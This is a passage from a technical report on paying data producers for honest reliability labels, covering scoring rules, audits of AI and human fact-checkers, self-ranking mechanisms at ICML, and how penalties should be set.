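| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | −∞ |

The logarithmic score is a language model's usual training loss with the sign reversed. It is awkward to use in a contract, because a site that states 100% and is marked wrong owes an infinite amount, even if the checker made the mistake. The quadratic score has a fixed worst case, but its expected value is so flat near the maximum that overstating reliability by ten percentage points lowers it by only 0.01.

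Neither rule requires the developer to check every claim. If the checker looks up one claim in ten, every label's expected score shrinks to a tenth, but the honest label's is still the highest. The site must not know in advance which claims the checker will check, and the chance of a check must not depend on the label.

### Calibration and informativeness

A site is calibrated if about 80% of the claims it labels "80%" are right, and likewise for its other labels. Calibration is a weaker achievement than it sounds. For example, three sites might each have 100 claims, 50 from careful articles and 50 from careless ones. At each site, 48 of the claims from careful articles are right, as are 32 of those from careless articles.

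| Labels on careful claims | Labels on careless claims | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | Yes | 0.160 |
| 100% | 80% | No | 0.148 |
| 96% | 64% | Yes | 0.134 |

The site that puts 80% on everything is perfectly calibrated, but its labels don't help the developer choose between articles. Informativeness is how well labels separate claims that are likely to be right from claims that aren't. The overconfident site's labels do separate them, so it gets a better Brier score than the calibrated site.

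The Brier score also penalises the earlier trick of labelling 90 obvious claims and ten coin-flips "95%" each, which passes a calibration test. The average score is 0.0475, and honest labels would have lowered it to 0.025.

### When the label itself earns money

So far we have ignored the label premium, which the site earns on top of its score. The premium gives the site a reason to overstate its reliability even under a proper score.

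Let the premium rise evenly with the stated probability, from nothing at 0% to *g* at 100%. The developer checks a share *a* of the claims (the audit rate) and charges the site *b* times the squared error on each one it checks. The site expects to earn

*g* × *r* − *a* × *b* × [(*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)]

Raising *r* slightly brings in *g* per unit and costs 2*ab*(*r* − *p*) per unit. The site stops where the two are equal:

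*r* = *p* + *g* / (2*ab*)

With a premium of $10, a stake of $500 and an audit rate of 0.1, the site adds 10 ÷ (2 × 0.1 × 500) = 0.1 to the reliability it states. A site that believes its claims are 70% reliable states 80% and gains 50 cents a claim.

If every site inflates its labels by ten points, the developer can correct labels in the middle of the range by subtracting ten points. But every site that believes 90% or more will state 100%, so the developer can't tell a 91% claim from a 99% one. The subtraction also requires the developer to know exactly what the label is worth to each site.

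A bigger stake reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. The developer needs *b* = $5,000 to reduce it to one point at the same audit rate. An honest site that is 70% confident in each claim would then expect to lose $105 per claim from uncertainty alone, so it would need a large flat fee to take part.

### Making the whole payment a proper score

The better repair is to stop treating the premium and the score as separate payments. The developer chooses a curve *G*(*p*), which is the amount it wants a site to expect for an honestly labelled claim of reliability *p*. The curve has to be convex, meaning that it gets steeper (or at least no flatter) as *p* rises. The developer then pays, in total,

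*G*(*r*) + *G*′(*r*) × (*x* − *r*)

where *G*′(*r*) is the slope of the curve at the stated probability. Honesty is the best choice for a geometric reason:

1. A site that believes *p* expects *x* to equal *p* on average, so by stating *r* it expects *G*(*r*) + *G*′(*r*) × (*p* − *r*).
2. That is the height, at *p*, of the straight line that touches the curve at *r*.
3. Such a line never rises above a convex curve, so the site can't expect more than *G*(*p*).
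4. By stating *r* = *p*, it gets exactly *G*(*p*).

Since the developer checks only a share *a* of the claims, it can pay *G*(*r*) for every claim at once and settle the second part, divided by *a*, on the claims it checks. For an honest site these settlements average zero. With *G*(*r*) = $10 × *r*² and one claim in ten checked, a site that believes 70% faces these terms:

| Site states | Paid at once | If checked and right | If checked and wrong | Expected total |
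|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $3.60 | +$48 | −$72 | $4.80 |
| 70% | $4.90 | +$42 | −$98 | $4.90 |
| 80% | $6.40 | +$32 | −$128 | $4.80 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $0 | −$200 | $4.00 |

The label still earns a premium of up to $10, but the site now does best by telling the truth. This works only if the premium is a nonlinear function of reliability. If the developer makes it exactly proportional, the expected total is $10 times *p* whatever the site states, so the site gains nothing by lying or by working out an honest number.

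The scheme has two practical limits. A small blog may not be able to pay the $98 or $200 it owes when a check goes against it. The formula also covers only the money the developer controls. If other buyers see the label too, and what they pay the site rises evenly from nothing at 0% to $2 at 100%, the site will again overstate its reliability by ten points.

The developer wants more accurate claims as well as honest labels. Under this curve, a site that raises a claim's reliability from 70% to 95% gains about $4.13. Spending $12 on an editor is therefore worthwhile only if the developer scores at least three such claims per article. Premiums could then reach $30 an article, three times the ceiling in the developer's test.

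### Padding an article with easy claims

A proper score gives the site no reason to misstate a claim's reliability, but it does reward the site for choosing claims that are easy to get right. "The heart pumps blood" earns the full $10. The site could add such sentences to every article, or split one finding into separate claims about the name of the drug, the year of the trial and the number of patients, and collect a premium for each.

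Scoring a fixed number of claims per article removes the incentive to add more. The developer should choose which claims to score after the article is delivered, favouring those that matter to a reader and those whose truth it can't guess.

The developer could instead pay only for improvement on its own guess, *q*, which it makes before seeing the label. It would pay a stake, say $100, times the difference between the guess's squared error and the label's. Including the guess's error doesn't change which label is best, and an honest site that gives the claim probability *p* expects to earn $100 × (*q* − *p*)². If the developer puts an obvious claim at 99% and the site is certain of it, the site expects one cent. If the developer puts a trial result at 60% and the site, having read the trial, puts it at 95%, the site expects $12.25.

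Unfortunately, this formula also pays for claims that are less reliable than the developer guessed. A site that writes a plausible falsehood and honestly labels it "0%" earns $36 if the developer's guess was 60%. It is safer to use the guess to choose which claims to score, and to pay for them on a curve that rises with reliability.

### How people respond to scoring rules

All of this assumes that producers work out what is best for them. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people do. They used a version of the quadratic score in which a better score earns a higher chance of winning a prize instead of more money. Honesty should then be the best strategy even for people who dislike risk, since everyone prefers a higher chance of the same prize.

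The participants, students in Pittsburgh, learned the chance that the experimenter had selected a red urn and not a blue one, for instance 8 in 10. They then had to state that chance. A participant who stated *q* won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the urn was red and 1 − *q*² if it was blue. The right answer was on the screen, so any other answer counted as a false report. About 60 people took part in each version:

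| What participants learned about the payment | False reports, all chances | False reports, chances other than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty is best, plus the winning chances for each answer | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Only that honesty is best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Showing people the incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports. With full information, the false answers leaned towards 50%, and the flatness of the quadratic score helps to explain why. Someone who knows the chance is 80% and states 70% lowers their overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%, but raises their chance of winning if the urn turns out to be blue, the less likely colour, from 36% to 51%. That looks like worthwhile protection against the unlikely result. One participant stayed at 50% "because you get a 75% chance of getting the $8 anyways".

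Withholding the details does not keep false reporting low for long. In another version, participants started without the figures but saw after each round what their answers had earned. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two.

Later work mostly supports the finding. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalyses the original data and confirms the pull towards the centre. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) finds that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under a different payment method, and attributes this to misunderstanding. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews the experiments on the subject and concludes that the most popular methods discourage honest answers. A team at the Technical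 University Bergakademie Freiberg reran the original experiment in October 2025, according to the trial's registration, *Replication* (2025).

Complicated payments may work no better than simply asking people what they believe. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several such payment methods online with asking people unpaid. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* reports that the methods that are better in theory did not always produce better data.

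Unlike a student playing for $8, a health site with thousands of labels at stake can hire someone to do the arithmetic, and insurance is worth less to it because its wins and losses largely even out. A lone blogger is closer to the student. The developer could tell small producers plainly that honest labels pay best and give them a calculator, though a third of the students' answers were false even with the calculator. It should also expect errors of about ten points from any producer, since under a quadratic score errors that small barely reduce the payment.

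### Paying for an article's effect on the model

The developer could skip the stated probability and pay for what the text does to the model. In this context, influence means the change in a model's error on a set of test questions when one piece of data joins the training set:

influence = test error without the data − test error with it

In *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression*, Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2019) pay each contributor in proportion to this number. Their model is a linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data points. They prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium. A contributor can't change the error of the model fitted without its data, so it wants the error of the model fitted with its data to be as small as possible. If everyone else is honest and the contributor knows nothing about the truth beyond its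 own observation, the best way to reduce that error is to report the observation. The proof assumes that contributors expect their errors to average zero and that there are enough other data points to fit a good model.

*Incentivizing and Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence Functions* extends the scheme and gives a stronger guarantee. If the test set is truthful and payments are large enough, each contributor almost certainly has a dominant strategy, which is either to be honest or to stay out. This guarantee is impossible in general without a trusted test set. If the developer builds the test set from the contributions and every other contributor swaps "yes" and "no", the data look just like honest data from a world where the true answers are reversed, so a contributor does best by swapping their answers too.

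For health articles, the weakest assumption is that a producer knows nothing else. Suppose the model is just the average of five sites' figures for how much a drug cuts deaths. One site knows that the true figure is 10% and that the other four will all report 12%. If it honestly reports 10%, it moves the average to 11.6%. If it reports 2%, it moves the average to exactly 10%, so the false report has more influence and earns more.

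Influence also measures usefulness, which isn't the same as truth. An accurate article about a disease that no test question covers earns nothing, and neither does the tenth accurate article about the same trial. In an experiment by Richardson and colleagues with 30 batches of 100 data points, influence fell steeply after the first few batches. They regard this as an advantage because it encourages people to contribute early and, if the developer processes data points one at a time, keeps payments from exceeding the value of the total improvement. But a careful site that published second would earn little.

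Measuring each article's exact influence requires retraining the model without that article, which is infeasible for a large language model and 1,000 articles. Richardson and colleagues use a mathematical approximation, which they tested on much smaller models. A developer could more realistically measure the influence of a site's whole archive, using test questions its publisher has never seen.

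### Asking producers to rank their own work

Sometimes the checker can't say whether an article is right, only give it a rough grade. The statistician Weijie Su designed the isotonic mechanism for this situation, with scientific peer review in mind. ("Isotonic" means order-preserving.) It works as follows:

1. Before seeing any review scores, an author ranks their own papers from best to worst.
2. If the reviewers' scores follow the same order, they stand.
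3. If they don't, the organisers replace them with the closest scores that do, as measured by the sum of squared changes.

For example, four papers get scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranks the third paper above the second. The adjusted scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

The adjustment never changes the total, so an author can't raise every score at once. A false ranking tends to pull scores together. If two papers deserve 8 and 4 and the author ranks them in reverse, both end up with 6. An author who gains more from one outstanding score than from two middling ones will therefore avoid false rankings.

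Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, proves that an author does best by reporting the true ranking of their papers under three conditions. The author must know the order, the reviewers' errors must follow the same distribution for every paper, and each additional point on a paper must be worth at least as much to the author as the one before. Su defends the last condition by noting that a best-paper award does far more for an author than a slightly better presentation slot.

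Su also proves that, in this setting, only comparisons between an author's own papers can get honest answers from every author who meets the conditions, so an author with one paper has nothing useful to contribute. Asking for exact grades invites inflation. The scoring rules above can get an honest probability for a single claim because they let the developer set payments to suit the purpose, while Su's organisers can only adjust scores.

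The health site's original contract would break the third condition. Suppose the checker grades articles from 1 to 10, and the developer pays $30 for a 6 or better and $10 otherwise. Two articles deserve 9 and 5, so the site earns $40 if it ranks them honestly. If it reverses the ranking, both articles get a 7 and it earns $60. To meet the condition, the developer would have to replace the cutoff with a payment that rises faster at higher grades.

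#### Trials at a machine learning conference

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has tried out these rankings since 2023. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,342 authors ranked a total of 2,592 papers that year. To see whether the rankings helped, the researchers took one random review score per paper, adjusted it to fit the rankings, and compared it with the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment cut the squared error by 19% to 23%, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings.

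The authors knew that their rankings would not affect any decision, so they had nothing to gain by lying. Only 59.4% said they would be likely to give the same ranking if it were used in decisions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that authors know which of their papers are better, though it is weak evidence that they would say so if the ranking affected a decision.

The rankings also contained information about future citations that reviewers missed. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, followed 1,527 of the papers for 16 months. Authors' top-ranked papers averaged about 20 citations, twice as many as their lowest-ranked ones, and 17 of the 22 most-cited papers had been ranked first by at least one of their authors. Citations measure attention more than correctness. Authors may also promote their favourites, but the result held up after the researchers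 accounted for self-citations and early posting.

ICML 2026 is the first conference at which the rankings have consequences. Su and Su explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the organisers compute the gap between each paper's original and adjusted scores. They tell the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, roughly how large the gap is but not its direction. An area chair can then re-examine the reviews or recruit another reviewer. The organisers combine co-authors' rankings by averaging the adjusted scores. Of the three methods tested in 2023, this one gave the largest improvement, but it is also the only one that does not generally guarantee honesty, even in theory.

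Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, accept that authors may have aims that the theory leaves out, such as helping a student's paper, and that they may learn to game the system over several years. Long rankings also improve scores more than short ones, which favours prolific authors. Splitting long lists into blocks by topic made the gains more even and still cut the squared error by about 21%. A scheme for articles would have the same problem, since a site with 1,000 articles can supply a far more useful ranking than a blog with two. Different producers' ratings would still lack a common scale, and *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) describes the same limit across research fields.

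A randomised experiment at ICML 2026 is measuring the effect of ranking length while the adjusted scores are used in real decisions. The organisers expected to report results later in the year, but none appear to be public yet. Even a good result would apply only partly to paid labels, because an author who submits a false ranking gains at most some extra attention from an area chair, while a health site could gain $20 on every article it lifts over a cutoff.

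## Measuring how often a false label would be caught

The scoring formulas assumed a checker who never makes mistakes, but real checkers miss some false labels and flag some true ones as false. The detection rate, *d*, is the chance that a check flags a false label, and the false alarm rate, *f*, is the chance that it flags a true one. A developer needs both numbers, because a checker who flagged every label would have a perfect detection rate but be useless.

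To estimate the two rates, the developer has to try the checker on claims whose truth it already knows:

1. Specialists examine several hundred claims from real articles, taking as long as they need, and record which are right, which are wrong and which they can't settle.
2. Hired writers add false claims and try to get them past the checker, for instance by inventing a quotation in support.
3. The checker examines the whole mixture without knowing which claims are which.
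4. The share of false claims that it flags is *d*, and the share of true claims that it flags is *f*.

The developer should calculate *d* separately for honest errors and for planted lies. An honest error, such as a misplaced decimal point, is often easy to spot once someone opens the trial. A liar picks claims that are hard to check and prepares evidence for them. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested how fabricated evidence affects seven language models, including GPT-5. In the harder version of the test, the models lost 43.8% to 82.5% of their original accuracy on false claims. With the same proportional loss, a checker with a *d* of 0.8 would catch only 14% to 45% of lies. A rival could also raise *f* by publishing fabricated evidence against a site's true claims, so the test should include some true claims with fabricated evidence against them.

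A small test gives only a rough estimate of *d*. If *d* is really 0.8, the estimate from 100 planted lies will usually fall between 0.72 and 0.88.

Public corrections are a poor substitute for such a test, because they rarely include claims that turned out to be true. On the social network X, users can write "Community Notes" about other people's posts. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked X's chatbot, Grok, about. Contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming 1,557 of these posts, but X displayed none of those notes, because its software excludes confirming notes. The displayed notes therefore provide no confirmed claims on which to count false alarms.

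### AI checkers

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring both rates for an AI checker that can search the web. Fact-checking specialists marked about 300 claims from AI answers to political questions as supported or unsupported, and senior experts settled their disagreements. A checker built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 then judged the same claims. The paper reports only the checker's average accuracy across the two kinds of claim, which was 75% with the two kinds weighted equally and 74% with every claim weighted equally. About a fifth of the claims were unsupported. These figures imply a *d* of about 0.77 and an *f* of about 0.27.

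The actual false alarm rate may be lower. A senior fact-checker reviewed over 200 cases in which the AI had rejected a claim that the specialists had accepted. In 60% of them, the AI was right or had a reasonable objection, for example to a statement that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained. If the same share applied to the test claims, clear false alarms would make up about 11% of verdicts on true claims.

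AI checkers do better when they are given the evidence. *LiveFact* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 evidence that contradicted 1,390 fake news claims. The model flagged 83% of them, called 11% ambiguous and accepted only three as real. *SciTrue* (2026), a system for checking scientific claims against supplied evidence, judged pairs of opposite claims. It got 96.2% of the pairs right in development after its builders added GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. However, it used the pairing to reach its answers, and a health site won't present each claim alongside its opposite. Both results support requiring producers to quote their supporting passages, provided the checker confirms that the quotations are real.

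Checking a claim is harder when the evidence has to be found in a large collection. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a small, 9-billion-parameter model on 293 claims. The model's accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points when it had to search full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, instead of a small store of relevant evidence.

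Even with the small store, the system often failed to use the evidence it had found. It answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, although it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model gave no definite verdict. In the other 18, it gave one, but the system's safety rules overturned it. Ten models from eight families showed both kinds of failure, so paying for more searches won't necessarily improve *d*.

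Tests on well-known claims can also make a checker look better than it is. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested models on over 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 46% of the model's answers linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim. With summaries of PolitiFact's articles in the prompt, the best model scored 0.90. These models are now old, but newer ones can also look up published verdicts, which won't exist for a health site's new claim about an obscure drug.

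A measured rate applies only to the conditions of the test. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 1,913 Japanese claims. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered a user's question than on supplementary ones, and they did worse when the evidence came from longer or multiple sources. A developer should therefore measure *d* and *f* on the claims it intends to check, with the evidence its checker will have.

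### Professional fact-checkers and their disagreements

Human experts disagree too. The specialists in *NewsBench* had an agreement score of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Most of their disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. For instance, they could reasonably differ over whether "most states" openly say that the UN Security Council has a legitimacy problem.

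Fact-checking organisations agree more often, at least on the claims that more than one of them chooses to check. Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025), in *FACTors*, summarise three comparisons:

- PolitiFact and Fact Checker, two US organisations, agreed on 49 of 77 shared claims (64%).
- Brazilian organisations agreed on 97 of 142 shared fact-checks during the 2022 election (68%).
- Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found different verdicts from Snopes and PolitiFact on 228 of 749 matching claims (30%). After allowing for the organisations' different rating scales, only one real conflict remained.

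The last comparison suggests that much of the disagreement is about the boundaries between categories such as "mostly true" and "half true". A developer can avoid some of it by defining its labels precisely. But a label that people agree on can still be wrong, and none of these comparisons gives a value for *d* or *f*.

Health claims may be harder still. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, asked five clinical experts to judge claims from Reddit posts using summaries of clinical trials. In the final round, everyone received the same ten summaries for each of five claims, yet agreement on the verdicts was only 0.124, on a similar scale. The round was very small and the posts were vaguer than a professional article should be, but the result shows that clinical expertise and trial evidence don't guarantee a usable verdict.

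### Ratings of whole news sites

Companies such as NewsGuard, which uses a scale from 0 to 100, have journalists rate the reliability of news sites. These ratings appear to have no published *d* or *f* for individual claims. The closest recent measurement is in *NewsBench*, where experts sorted cited sources into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic and commercial. Their agreement score for source types was 0.83, much higher than for claims.

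A good source doesn't guarantee a correct claim. When Wilde and colleagues tested four AI models, Claude Opus 4.7 cited the best sources, with an average quality score of 81.5, but only 58.9% of its answers were free of false claims. GPT-5.5's sources scored 74.3, and 91.1% of its answers were free of false claims. These figures measure how models use sources, not how accurate the sources are, but they are a reason not to treat the quality of a source as a proxy for the accuracy of a claim.

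Like a single label for the whole site, a rating treats good and weak articles the same, so *d* and *f* are always equal within one site. The rating can help a developer decide which sites to audit first, but it can't show which labels are false.

### Claims that nobody can settle

In 20 of the 25 judgements in the final round of the medical study, the expert found no relevant trial. Joseph and colleagues give four reasons why trials can't settle some claims:

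- The claim doesn't involve a treatment or anything else that a trial could test.
- The trial would be unethical, such as one that made people smoke.
- The trial would be impractical, such as one on how grapefruit affects a particular pair of epilepsy drugs.
- The answer would be of too little medical use for anyone to run the trial.

Obscure subjects cause the same difficulty. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) checked 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles written by a language model. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94% to 56%, while the share shown to be false stayed below 2%. The rest were unverifiable. AI checkers are also bad at recognising such claims. Pavlíček and colleagues note that in a 2025 competition, no system scored above 0.1 out of 1 for claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

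Unverifiable claims lower the overall detection rate, *d*. If a checker catches 80% of the false claims it can settle, but nobody can check 40% of a producer's false claims, *d* is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The developer could refuse to pay a premium for claims without a checkable source, but some honest reporting, such as an interview with an anonymous nurse, would also lose the premium.

### Why most flagged labels can be true

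Suppose 5% of 1,000 labels are false, *d* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.1:

| Labels | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 false | 40 | 10 |
| 950 true | 95 | 855 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged labels, or about 30%, are false. With the rates implied by *NewsBench*, the figure would be 13%. If the health site instead marks all 1,000 of its articles high, 400 labels are false. The checker flags 320 of those and 60 true ones, so 84% of the flagged labels are false. A flag is more likely to be right when lying is common, so a scheme that makes producers honest will mostly flag true labels.

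A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. In the example with 5% false labels, it would confirm 32 of the 40 correct flags and about ten of the 95 wrong ones, so about 77% of the confirmed flags would be right, but 18 false labels would be missed instead of ten. Two AI checkers that read the same search results will often make the same mistakes, so the second check should use a different method, such as a person reading the original trial.

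### Judging a producer on many claims

The developer can also judge the producer instead of the individual label. Suppose a site promises that at most 5% of its claims are wrong, and a perfect checker examines 50 of them at random. The developer flags the site if six or more are wrong. If errors are independent, this rule catches a site with a 20% error rate about 95% of the time and wrongly flags a site with a 5% error rate about 4% of the time.

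An imperfect checker upsets this calculation. With *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, the honest site appears to have more errors than it does:

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13.5%

The same rule would now wrongly flag the honest site about 68% of the time. The site with 20% errors appears to have 24%, which is much closer to the honest site's figure, so the developer needs a larger sample to tell them apart. If the developer checks 150 claims and flags a site at 28 or more apparent errors, it would catch about 95% of bad sites and wrongly flag about 5% of honest ones, which is roughly the original performance.

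This correction depends on an accurate estimate of the false alarm rate, *f*. If *f* is really 0.15, the honest site appears to have about 18% errors, and the developer wrongly flags it about half the time. Errors also tend to come in groups, since an editor who misreads one trial may get five claims wrong. Sampling only one claim from each article reduces this problem.

### Scoring labels without knowing the truth

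*Data Reliability Scoring* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to score one source's labels when nobody can check them directly. The developer needs a separate observation that is related to the truth, but doesn't need to know how the two are related. In one of the paper's examples, an insurer might compare a hospital's diagnoses with cheap blood tests. For the health site, the observation could be whether an automatic check flags an article.

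If the labels are truthful, articles marked high and articles marked low should attract objections at very different rates. Every weak article that the site marks high makes the two groups more alike. The Gram determinant score measures how different the groups are. For two labels and two possible observations it is

score = (*A* × *D* − *B* × *C*)²

Here *A* is the share of all articles that were marked high and drew an objection, and *B* is the share that were marked high and drew none. *C* and *D* are the same shares for articles marked low. If (*A*, *B*) and (*C*, *D*) are drawn as arrows from the same point, the score is the squared area of the parallelogram with those arrows as sides. As the two groups' objection rates become more alike, the arrows point in more similar directions and the area shrinks. With more categories, the area becomes a volume.

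Suppose the automatic check objects to 80% of weak articles and 10% of good ones. The developer doesn't need to know these rates. The site has 600 good articles and 400 weak ones:

| What the site does | High, objection | High, no objection | Low, objection | Low, no objection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels truthfully | 60 | 540 | 320 | 80 | 0.028 |
| Marks half the weak articles high | 220 | 580 | 160 | 40 | 0.007 |
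| Marks everything high | 380 | 620 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps "high" and "low" | 320 | 80 | 60 | 540 | 0.028 |

Marking half the weak articles high cuts the score to a quarter. The score works when the rates are unknown because it is the product of two factors. One depends only on how well the observation separates good articles from weak ones, and the other depends only on the labels. A better automatic check would therefore multiply every score in the table by the same number and leave the ranking unchanged. Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, essentially no other score has this property.

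Their experiments support the theory. In simulated data with 4,000 items and five categories, they corrupted up to half of the labels in six ways, and in each case the score fell steadily as more labels were corrupted. The score also tracked corruption in the labels of 10,000 photographs, where the observation was a neural network's description of each image.

The third experiment used 209 months of US employment figures, which the government revises after publication. The observation was the change in taxes withheld from pay. The first release scored 3.5 million, the figures revised a month later scored 24.9 million, and the final figures scored 33.9 million. The score ranked the versions in the expected order without using the true employment figures. But none of the three experiments tested someone trying to beat the score. The revisions corrected honest errors, and the corruption in the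 other two experiments followed fixed rules.

### What the score can't detect

The last row of the table shows a site that calls every good article "low" and every weak one "high", yet scores as well as an honest site. Its data look exactly like those from an honest site where the automatic check objects to 80% of good articles and 10% of weak ones, rather than the reverse. A developer that doesn't know whether the check objects more often to good or weak articles can't tell the two situations apart. Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that any score that ranked true labels above swapped ones in one situation would rank them below in the other, so a better formula wouldn't help. The developer needs some outside knowledge, such as a few articles that a checker has verified.

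They prove two further limits:

- **Categories that look alike:** if the automatic check objects equally often to careless articles and fraudulent ones, no score can reveal that a site mixes them up. The same problem arises when the pattern for one category is a blend of the patterns for others.
- **Counting errors:** no score can always rank the dataset with fewer wrong labels first, even if most labels in every category are right. In one example with three categories, two different situations produce identical data. In one of them, the first dataset has 20% errors and the second has 30%. In the other, the first has 40.8% and the second 40.4%.

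The score guarantees that truthful labels score higher than any false ones except a complete relabelling, such as the swap, if the observation separates the categories. It also ranks labels above a noisier version of themselves, as long as the true category remains the most common answer. The guarantee about numbers of errors is much weaker. For a site with 600 good and 400 weak articles, it applies only if fewer than about 0.2% of labels are wrong, which allows one error among the 1,000 articles. The proof doesn't cover higher error rates, though the experiments suggest that the score is useful well above this limit.

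A developer who used the score to compare producers would face two more problems. First, the guarantees apply to different labels for the same articles, but the score also depends on how many of the articles are weak. With the same automatic check, an honest site with 50% weak articles scores almost eight times as high as an honest site with 10%. Second, the site must write its labels without seeing the check's result. If the health site could run the check itself and labeled an article low whenever the check flagged it, it would score 0.056, twice as much as for telling the truth.

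### Credibility from agreement between documents

Another approach is to give more credibility to documents that resemble other documents on the same question. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, turn each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the squared distance between every pair. They assume that an unseen true document exists and that the others scatter around it independently. The distance of document A from the truth is then

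(distance AB + distance AC − distance BC) ÷ 2

If the three distances are 3, 6 and 7, A is at distance 1 from the truth, B at 2 and C at 5. A document's credibility is one divided by its distance, so A gets 1, B gets 0.5 and C gets 0.2.

Adila and colleagues used these scores when a model answered questions from retrieved documents, not in training. Giving the model Mistral 7B each document's credibility raised its accuracy on one set of questions from 59.7% to 64.3%. The method usually helped, but on one test it lowered the accuracy of another model, Gemma 7B, from 26.6% to 22.6%.

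The method can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable. Adila and colleagues consider this rare among retrieved documents, but it is a real risk in health news. If four sites copy an exaggerated press release and a fifth bases its article on the trial itself, the fifth looks least credible. The method would probably also miss small factual differences, such as between "cut deaths by 10%" and "cut deaths by 12%". Agreement can suggest which articles to check, but it is weak evidence that a label is false. Paying producers for agreement adds another problem, because they can then coordinate.

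### Filtering by influence, and catching lies before training

A developer can use an article's influence on a model's test error to set payment and also to filter out text that makes the model worse. But this finds a false claim only if the test includes a question about it and the developer knows the right answer, in which case the developer could often check the claim directly.

An influence filter has trouble detecting a falsehood that many sites repeat. Suppose a model averages 1,000 sites' figures for how much a drug cuts deaths. One site reports the true figure, 10%, and the other 999 report 12%, which they copied from a press release. The average is 11.998%. Removing one false report changes it by about 0.000002 percentage points, so each copy looks harmless on its own. To see their combined effect, the developer would have to remove all the copies together, which requires knowing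 in advance which articles are copies.

An influence filter can also discard good text, because the tenth accurate article about a trial may look as worthless as a false one. The filter needs a trained model, so a developer that wants to protect its main model has to run the filter on a smaller one first.

Timing matters for every kind of check. If the developer catches a false label before training, it can correct the label or drop the article, so the model doesn't learn the claim from that article. If the developer catches the label after training, it can still penalise the site, but it must also retrain the model or teach it the correct claim. Other copies of the falsehood may remain in the training data.

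Later checks can use more evidence. In the study of X, 968 of the posts that users asked Grok about eventually displayed a Community Note, but only 55 had one before the first question to Grok. A developer could wait to train on articles about new trials until other researchers have had time to respond, and check a sample of older articles again after training. In those later checks, the developer should judge whether the label was reasonable given the evidence available when the site wrote it. Otherwise *f* will rise whenever new evidence changes medical conclusions.

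## Setting audit rates and penalties

Once a developer knows how often its checker catches false labels and wrongly flags true ones, it can work out how large the penalty for a false label should be. The penalty must be large enough that producers don't gain by lying. But false alarms mean that careful producers will sometimes be penalized too, so it must be small enough that they still find the high label worth earning.

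Suppose the health site sells its articles in five-part series, with one label per series. The premium and the cost of reliability then rise fivefold, to *g* = $100 and *c* = $60. The developer audits 5% of the series marked high (*a* = 0.05), and its checker has a *d* of 0.8 and an *f* of 0.1. When the checker judges a label false, the site loses the premium and pays a penalty, *F*.

### The smallest and largest workable penalty

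If the site marks a weak series high, the chance that the developer audits the label and catches the lie is *ad* = 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. Compared with marking the series low, the site expects to gain

*g*(1 − *ad*) − *adF*

Lying doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which means

*F* ≥ *g*(1 − *ad*) / (*ad*) = $100 × 0.96 / 0.04 = $2,400

If the site instead spends *c* on making the series reliable, it pays the penalty only when the checker makes a mistake, with probability *af* = 0.005. Compared with leaving the series weak and marking it low, it expects to gain

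*g*(1 − *af*) − *afF* − *c*

This is zero or more, so the careful site still takes part, if

*F* ≤ (*g*(1 − *af*) − *c*) / (*af*) = ($99.50 − $60) / 0.005 = $7,900

Any penalty between $2,400 and $7,900 therefore works. At $2,400, a site that falsely marks 200 weak series high can expect ten audits and eight penalties. It keeps 192 premiums, worth $19,200, and pays the same amount in penalties. A site that makes all 200 series reliable can expect one false alarm. It keeps $19,900 in premiums, spends $12,000 on editing, pays one $2,400 penalty and is left with $5,500.

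The range moves with the audit rate:

| Audit rate | Smallest penalty that deters lying | Largest penalty a careful site will accept |
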